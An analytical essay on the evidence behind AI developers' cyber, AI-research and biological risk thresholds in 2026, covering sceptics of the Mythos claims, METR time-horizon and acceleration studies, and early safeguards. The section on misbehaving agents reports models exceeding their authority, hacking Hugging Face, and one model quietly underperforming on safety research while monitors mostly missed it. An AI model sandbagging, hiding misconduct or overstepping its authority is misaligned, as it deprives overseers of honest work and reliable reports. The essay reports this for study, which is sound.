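### What the sceptics and Sacks conceded

The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play", according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype*. He thought defenders still had the advantage because AI was better at finding and fixing flaws than at turning them into attacks. That had been true of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had said much the same a month earlier, but the Firefox results suggest it was no longer true of Mythos Preview. Still, Schneier wrote that those who were panicking were right about the problem and that a "sea change" would come sooner than anyone was ready for.

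In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie made the better objection that Anthropic had published a "highlight reel" without saying how often the model raised false alarms. They also worried that the company had given access mainly to big software vendors, leaving out people who understand medical devices or industrial equipment. Yet they took its decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness.

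The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, pointed out that Anthropic had run the Firefox test without sandboxing, which confines an attacker who gets into one part of a program. He was right that the 181 exploits would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user's browser. But Carlini and colleagues described a separate browser exploit that did escape the sandbox, so his objection applies to only part of their evidence.

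Marcus also thought Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than earlier models. Cal Newport agreed in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, noting that Mythos scored 83.1% on a security benchmark where Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%, and that Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 unknown flaws. The gain looks larger when measured by failures, which fell by about half. Newport also listed AISLE's experiment twice, as though two teams had done it, and a reader corrected him in the comments. LeCun, Schneier and Newport all drew on AISLE, so the sceptics relied on fewer independent tests than their number suggested.

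David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering since 2025, but The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* quotes him as saying that the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously". He added that it was "hard to ignore that Anthropic has a history of scare tactics". Sacks was treating the company's motives and its evidence as separate questions, since a company can exaggerate habitually and still be right about a particular model. His concession counts for more than praise from an ally would, though he was reacting in the week of the announcement and had no test results of his own.

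### From restricted release to general release

On 22 May, Anthropic published some of the evidence that Schneier and Lie wanted. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be serious.

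That rate is impressive for an automated search, but worse than Anthropic's first figures implied. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger sample, more than a third of the supposedly serious flaws turned out to be minor or not flaws at all.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The general release followed within days. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and restricted Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Marcus's scathing *The revenge of Claude Mythos* summed up the industry's routine as "Scare, hype, release" and described Fable as Mythos with some guardrails added.

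He has a point about the timing. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like these, and it released Fable 5 about three weeks later. But it also said in May that it would release such models once it had better safeguards, so the release did not reverse its stated plan. No cyber misuse of Fable was known by the end of August, which is mildly encouraging, but that covers less than three months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

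The Trump administration reacted more strongly than Marcus did. In mid-June it barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security, so Anthropic suspended both for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls about two weeks later, after working with the company. Officials with no sympathy for "doomers" had treated the models as dangerous, at least briefly. They might also have had political reasons, given their feud with Anthropic, so their reaction is weaker evidence than AISI's tests.

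### Which predictions held?

Anthropic correctly predicted that other developers would soon have similar models. AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same month and counts both among the largest jumps it has seen. By September, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the Critical level for cyberattack. Schneier had also said that Mythos Preview was unlikely to be unique, so the outcome supports him as much as Anthropic.

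Open models are catching up with closed ones. In July, AISI found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current lag holds for Mythos Preview, open models would reach its level between August and November 2026. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since users can remove an open model's safeguards.

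The most alarming forecast has not come true so far. In April, Wendy Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks told reporters that she expected "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected to AI agents before the end of the year. None of the attacks in Anthropic's September report was close to catastrophic. Events have therefore supported Marcus's advice not to panic more than Whitmore's prediction, but his belief that Mythos Preview was merely incremental is hard to reconcile with AISI's measurements.

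Anthropic's own forecast was more cautious. Carlini and colleagues expected a transition that "may be tumultuous" and then a lasting advantage for defenders. That advantage is still a prediction. The 2026 attacks fit the tumultuous transition, but they involved weaker models, and Anthropic supplied most of the evidence for its own forecast.

### Who is gaining, attackers or defenders?

Defenders using Mythos Preview have found far more software flaws than attackers are known to have found with any model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

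Fixing the flaws has been much slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75, or 14%. If the checked sample is typical, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so the patches covered about 2%. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed some of the patches. But maintainers are often volunteers, and several said they were overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use, and patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

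Patches also don't address much of the harm that attackers have done. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen login details, which work just as well on software with no flaws. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on the speed and breadth of whole operations was a more pronounced risk than its ability to produce exploits in bulk. For OpenAI's High threshold, the observed harm therefore mainly supports concern about automated operations, while concern about AI-made exploits still depends mostly on tests.

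The benefits are also uneven. Glasswing's first partners included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, which have large security teams and can act on what the model finds. The victims in the 2026 cases included an education company, a retailer and hotel suppliers. Better software from the big vendors will give such organisations some protection, but only if they install the updates, and it won't help when attackers can buy an employee's password.

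## What evidence stands behind the autonomy and AI research thresholds?

People have tried to make biological weapons, and hackers have used AI models to steal data, but no AI system has permanently escaped human control or set off runaway self-improvement. Accelerationists can therefore argue that the thresholds for autonomy and AI research rest on theory and extrapolation from trends.

Critics could also argue that while a model that crosses a biological threshold could help someone kill people, a company that crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold may only have done two years' work in one. On this view, any harm would come later, by a route nobody has observed. Some critics who do not want to speed up AI make a related complaint. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of AI systems escaping human oversight relies on broken metaphors, which misdirect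 public concern and derail regulation.

The case for these thresholds depends on three claims: that models can do AI research, that this sharply speeds up progress, and that the result is catastrophic. Researchers can test the first two with measurements, but the third still depends mostly on theory.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The model may finish much sooner, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

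*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Single figures are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, so few could distinguish it from a better one. For the longest tasks, METR had also often estimated how long a person would take instead of timing anyone. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that February that most of the tasks behind its original estimates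 took people eight hours or less.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR and used to work at Open Philanthropy, so accelerationists would count her as part of the movement. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks. She extrapolated from a trend line, as the critics complain, but her prediction could have failed.

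The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is less sensitive to these errors because an error that affects every task in the same proportion moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The errors would not be proportional if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

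### Tasks with checkable answers

The larger weakness is that METR's time horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This method works best on the same kind of task, such as programming and mathematics problems, so time horizons measure models where training has helped most.

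METR's update therefore included some work that is harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but choosing what to study next requires the kind of judgement that models lacked in these two examples.

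Developers' records of their own work give lower figures than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that runs a trained model. Finishing just under half of the research tasks implies a horizon of very roughly three hours on OpenAI's real work, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

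Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He found that METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These estimates were inferred from the models' scores on a general index of ability, not measured directly by METR, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Even so, taking 27 hours to mean that a model can replace an employee for three days overestimates what it can do.

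Even so, there is evidence that models can do some AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

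The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Using difficult points may favour Claude, since the human was most likely to have gone wrong there, but the improvement took only five months.

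Whole research projects remain much harder for models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that they had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". They plan to repeat the test as models improve. Overall, the evidence shows that models can do a good deal of the work of AI research once a person has defined it, but the evidence that they can run a research programme is weak.

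### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that sceptics still cite. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

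METR did not find a slowdown again in its second trial, which began later that year and had its results published in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thought these figures probably understated AI's benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where it helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that the data were too distorted to show how much. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

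The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today than the slowdown, because AI companies often rely on what their staff report. In a LessWrong discussion, wunan and others considered an Anthropic report in which heavy Claude users estimated their own gains, with a median of twofold and a mean of over threefold. One contributor did not believe the estimates, citing METR's trial.

METR (2026) made similar criticisms when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.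 In this case Anthropic used weak evidence to reassure people, whereas accelerationists suspect it of exaggerating risk.

### Does automation speed up progress?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate or understate Claude's part. A consistent bias could not easily produce so large an increase, so Claude's share almost certainly grew, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

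Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the company was moving. If people at a company lead 100 projects and Claude takes on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude leads 26% of the projects (35 of 135) without taking over any of the original 100. The company's gain depends entirely on whether the extra 35 are worth doing.

Counts of code have the same problem. The Next Web reported that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day human researchers do. But if a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, the week's work still takes 55% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times faster overall. OpenAI wrote that research has many potential bottlenecks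 and that overall progress probably would not keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the gap could be. AI progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, but more research labour improves only the algorithms. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

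Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms. If a company's labour becomes nine times as productive while its computing power stays the same, it finds improvements only three times as fast (√9 = 3). She therefore estimates that AI must multiply research labour by about four to nine to double overall progress. As the easy discoveries run out, keeping up the faster pace takes more labour, and she puts the figure for late 2026 at around ten. On the same assumptions, doubling every researcher's productivity would raise the overall pace by only about 20%.

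Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to what Cotra's calculation requires. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to discount that figure. Developers in the trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. A similar error would reduce twelvefold to eightfold. In Cotra's simple model, before allowing for easy discoveries running out, an eightfold gain would still raise the overall pace by about 90%. But if labour counts for only a third in the search for algorithms, and computing power for the rest, the increase falls to 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on labour's share, which nobody has measured well.

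### METR's inside look at Anthropic

The best evidence about the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

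The result surprised people at METR. Mowshowitz notes that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise makes it harder to accuse them of finding what they wanted to find.

However, outsiders can check very little of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published case centres on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

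An index built from benchmarks also tends to favor tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI, which created the public index, looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that AI ability may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on the index while their judgement about research improves more slowly.

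Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up a good deal, and AI is probably the main reason. The lower end of METR's range, however, is a 30% increase, which would be useful to the company but not a sharp break with the past.

### From faster research to catastrophe

Many forecasts of catastrophe begin with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months, the next of the same size takes six, and the one after that three. If each improvement keeps taking half as long as the last, any number of them will be finished within 24 months. But if each takes slightly longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries are gone, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

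Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the link from better models to labour is much stronger than he had believed. The findings also count against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent even a doubling of the pace of progress. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

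Lifland and colleagues are more confident. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI company will have AI researchers that outperform a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They were right to change their minds in response to evidence, but a forecast that moves this far after one heavily redacted report is a weak basis for predicting when the danger will arrive.

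Anthropic has argued that an intelligence explosion, though not a catastrophe in itself, might lead to one, according to a summary by The Decoder. If models build their successors with little human involvement, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) could pass from one generation to the next and compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". People would also have less time to examine each model before the next one replaced it.

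According to an older argument, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. This assumes that a model pursues a goal consistently enough to plan for it. Seymour denies this, comparing a model's goals to a thermostat's. Both this argument and the newer one describe how people could lose control, but neither includes a probability, and nobody has observed the whole sequence of events.

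### What Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think

Kapoor and colleagues are useful critics because they accept much of what the developers say about the technology. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to be setting up a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards it. But they see a "growing chasm" between models' abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they think most tests of self-improvement cover only checkable tasks.

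They also dispute that powerful AI would rapidly transform the world, arguing that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI might design drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found better ways to test them. They think many AI executives ignore such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who put most of their effort into slowing the technology down.

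This argument is stronger for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A new drug needs the cooperation of hospitals, patients and regulators, but an attacker or a malfunctioning agent needs nobody's approval. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without needing any institution to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient so that it can withstand dangerous models that alignment and restrictions have failed to stop, and they do not claim that bottlenecks make AI safe.

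Their position supports accelerationist doubts about a sudden takeover and about how well developers measure progress, but it does not support treating the danger as imaginary. Their finding about rejected papers does not contradict METR's report, because models can speed up research a great deal by handling the well-defined parts while people choose the questions.

### What misbehaving agents show

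AI agents have already acted against their developers' wishes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor and can sometimes hide misconduct when testers instruct it to. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable.

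These findings show that a model can quietly fail to do what its developer wants, and that the developer may not notice. This matters for loss of control because developers hope to use AI to make later AI safe. The findings do not show a model pursuing power or resisting shutdown. OpenAI linked the poor work to the model's ethical doubts, and thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that the hacking incident was a security failure and that calling the model "rogue" shifts the blame from the company to its product. They are right about who is responsible, but the thresholds are partly meant to guard against companies failing to contain their own models.

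### Thresholds that keep moving

Developers have rewritten these thresholds more than any others. They have demoted self-replication, as described earlier, and changed how they define the research thresholds. OpenAI's first framework grouped self-improvement and survival without human help as "model autonomy", while the 2025 version has a separate category for self-improvement. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a threshold for AI research. A model would meet part of it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

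Anthropic then ran short of tests that could show whether a model was below that level. By early 2026 models were scoring near the top of its automated tests, so the company relied on the staff survey that METR criticised. The current version refers to replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress, and has no entry-level test.

Accelerationists can reasonably say that the threshold is weak because nobody can measure it and Anthropic keeps rewriting it. But Anthropic made it harder to cross by dropping the entry-level test, which is odd for a company trying to raise the alarm. People who worry about AI have at least as much reason to object.

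The rewrite also changed who can gather the evidence. An outside tester with access to a model can check whether it does an entry-level researcher's job. But only Anthropic has the records needed to tell whether its progress has doubled, and it can be sure only after the fact. METR had complained in its review that Anthropic overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before full automation. The current wording covers that danger, but outsiders now depend on what Anthropic lets them see.

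Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more about six weeks later, in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. Cotra notes that the company warned in its share prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and stated shortly afterwards that it had.

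Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic was past the threshold, but that depends on how the threshold's wording is read. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That falls short if automation must account for the whole doubling, but it is enough if the pace must have doubled with automation as the main reason. The baseline is also unclear. Cotra writes that METR compared the past year with the 12 months before it, while Mowshowitz gives a period starting in March 2024. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, so if AI was already helping during METR's comparison period, the true speedup could be larger than METR's figure.

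## Why do developers add safeguards before any harm is observed?

Within ten weeks in mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with biological safeguards that they were not sure it needed. No attack had prompted them, and no test had shown that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Accelerationists can reasonably cite all three decisions as policy based on fear, so assessing their objection requires examining the reasons the companies gave.

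### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the company's first biological threshold to need only ordinary safeguards. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. So before it had finished testing its next leading model, Anthropic decided to give that model a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even if nobody had yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they were necessary, and it expected to improve them through use.

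Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. The model had clearly beaten 3.7 Sonnet in tests, and people who used it in a small trial had written better attack plans, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The laboratory evidence was much weaker. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped, though everyone did surprisingly well. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them and that it might later remove them.

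By then, the burden of proof that the company had adopted in its policy in October 2024 meant it had to either apply ASL-3 or hold Opus 4 back, so that earlier decision was the more important one.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones as they appear. To train them, Anthropic described three kinds of use (forbidden, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and harmless) and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are methods of repeatedly getting round a model's restrictions, because it thinks a weapons project would need help over many conversations. For the same reason, the classifiers were not meant to stop someone from looking up a single fact, such as the formula for sarin.

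Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed because the files are so large. The controls are meant to stop criminals and terrorists, not the most capable state hackers.

The activation drew criticism from people who wanted more caution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and had since dropped the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic could both revise the policy and judge its own compliance, which should worry accelerationists as much as safety advocates.

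### OpenAI and Google DeepMind act on similar doubts

In June 2025, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its coming models would reach the High level, and argued that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened first. It admitted that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks with other software. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure papers. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside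 experts rated the agent's success on biological tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but they found mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars for someone with some experience.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, noted that in OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, the agent performed much like o3, which OpenAI had kept below its High threshold. The analysis argued that each recent improvement looked minor but that together such improvements could take a model over the threshold. Considering them together is a sensible way to deal with gradual progress, because a company that compares each model only with the one before it may never see a large enough jump. It also means that OpenAI could have applied the High classification one model earlier or later on nearly the same evidence.

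Google DeepMind followed on 1 August. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an "early alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a warning level that comes before the critical level. The company wrote that it needed further study to tell whether the model had reached the critical level, and it added safeguards in the meantime. Google DeepMind has since made early action routine. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before models reach its critical levels, and in April 2026 the company added a lower tier of levels to track.

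### Why not wait for proof?

The companies and their defenders give several reasons for acting early, and these support different safeguards. One reason is that safeguards take a long time to build. In his commentary for METR, Luca Righetti writes that the recent biology classifiers probably took teams of engineers months. A company that started work only after a worrying trial would have to rush its safeguards or delay its model. But a company can build and test classifiers without switching them on, and Righetti himself distinguishes when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. The long build time therefore strongly supports preparing early but gives little reason to restrict customers.

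A better reason to switch the safeguards on is that trials are slow. Active Site published its laboratory results nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic, which had helped to sponsor the trial, complained in February 2026 that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quicker tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high.

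Righetti's proposal to run trials every six months depends on whether the developer can reverse its release decisions. He thinks a few months of higher risk between trials may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but not if nobody can undo the release, the stakes are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

Opus 4 was a closed model, so one could use his condition to argue that Anthropic should have released it with ordinary filters and tightened them later. He estimates that a model crossing his trigger would add about 0.9 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. A six-month wait would therefore have added about 0.45 points if Opus 4 had crossed it, and nothing otherwise. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that risk.

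A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. The thief can run the model without filters for as long as they like, so it makes sense to secure the weights before anyone is sure what the model can do. This argument justifies security controls, but not restrictions on paying customers, which do nothing to stop a thief. The damage from a theft may also fade as open models catch up, since the stolen model will eventually be no better than those anyone can download.

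Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, questions the emphasis on securing model weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he worries that the push for ASL-3 may have led the company to neglect less glamorous security work that would protect it against many kinds of attack.

Developers also add safeguards early because using them exposes faults, and this reason has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI first tried its biological safeguards on models below the High level, including o3, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review process. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. They found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic developed remedies for them.

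Anthropic took much longer to notice a worse fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, many of them hired by vendors whose screening could not have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. A later search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

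The incident supports the case for practising early, because Anthropic found the gap before it released its most capable models to the public. It also shows that the safeguards protected less than the company believed. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar faults remained undiscovered.

The companies' remaining reason is the size of the harm. Developers usually learn from small failures, but the first successful attack with a contagious virus could kill many people. Anthropic calls this a "low-probability/high-impact" risk and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about how large it is. Some people seem willing to try such an attack. WDBO (2026) reports that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. However, the size of a possible disaster can be used to justify almost any precaution if nobody has to say how likely the disaster is.

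### A rule for acting early

One way to force the question is to compare expected benefits with costs. A developer should act when

p × r × D > C

Here p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, D is the added harm per year if it has, r is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is their yearly cost.

Suppose p and r are both 10%, and take Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year for D. The safeguards are then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. Adding them would be right at any lower cost, even though the model is probably harmless and the safeguards would stop only a tenth of the harm if it were not. A developer therefore doesn't need proof before acting. But the result changes in proportion to each number, and "we cannot rule it out" doesn't give a value for p.

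| Chance the model has crossed (p) | Share of harm prevented (r) | Added annual harm (D) | Value of the safeguards per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | 10% | $36 billion (Righetti's estimate at a worldwide value of life) | $360 million |
| 1% | 10% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| 10% | 1% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | $100 billion | $1 million |

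For Opus 4, a p of 10% was not alarmist by the standards of the time. Righetti's $100 billion figure applies to a model that raises graduates' success in the laboratory by ten percentage points, and forecasters expected Active Site's trial to show a gain of about 15 points on its simpler tasks. The trial's results then made even a ten-point gain look unlikely for mid-2025 models. It therefore seems that Anthropic acted reasonably on what experts believed in May 2025, and that by February 2026 it had good reason to lower p for that model.

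The share of harm prevented depends largely on what attackers do when a model refuses to help them. Suppose that 30% of capable attackers would rely on one company's model, and that its safeguards stop two-thirds of them. If half of the attackers who are stopped give up, the safeguards prevent 10% of the harm (0.3 × ⅔ × 0.5). If 95% of them switch successfully to another model, the safeguards prevent only 1%, and are worth $100 million a year instead of $1 billion.

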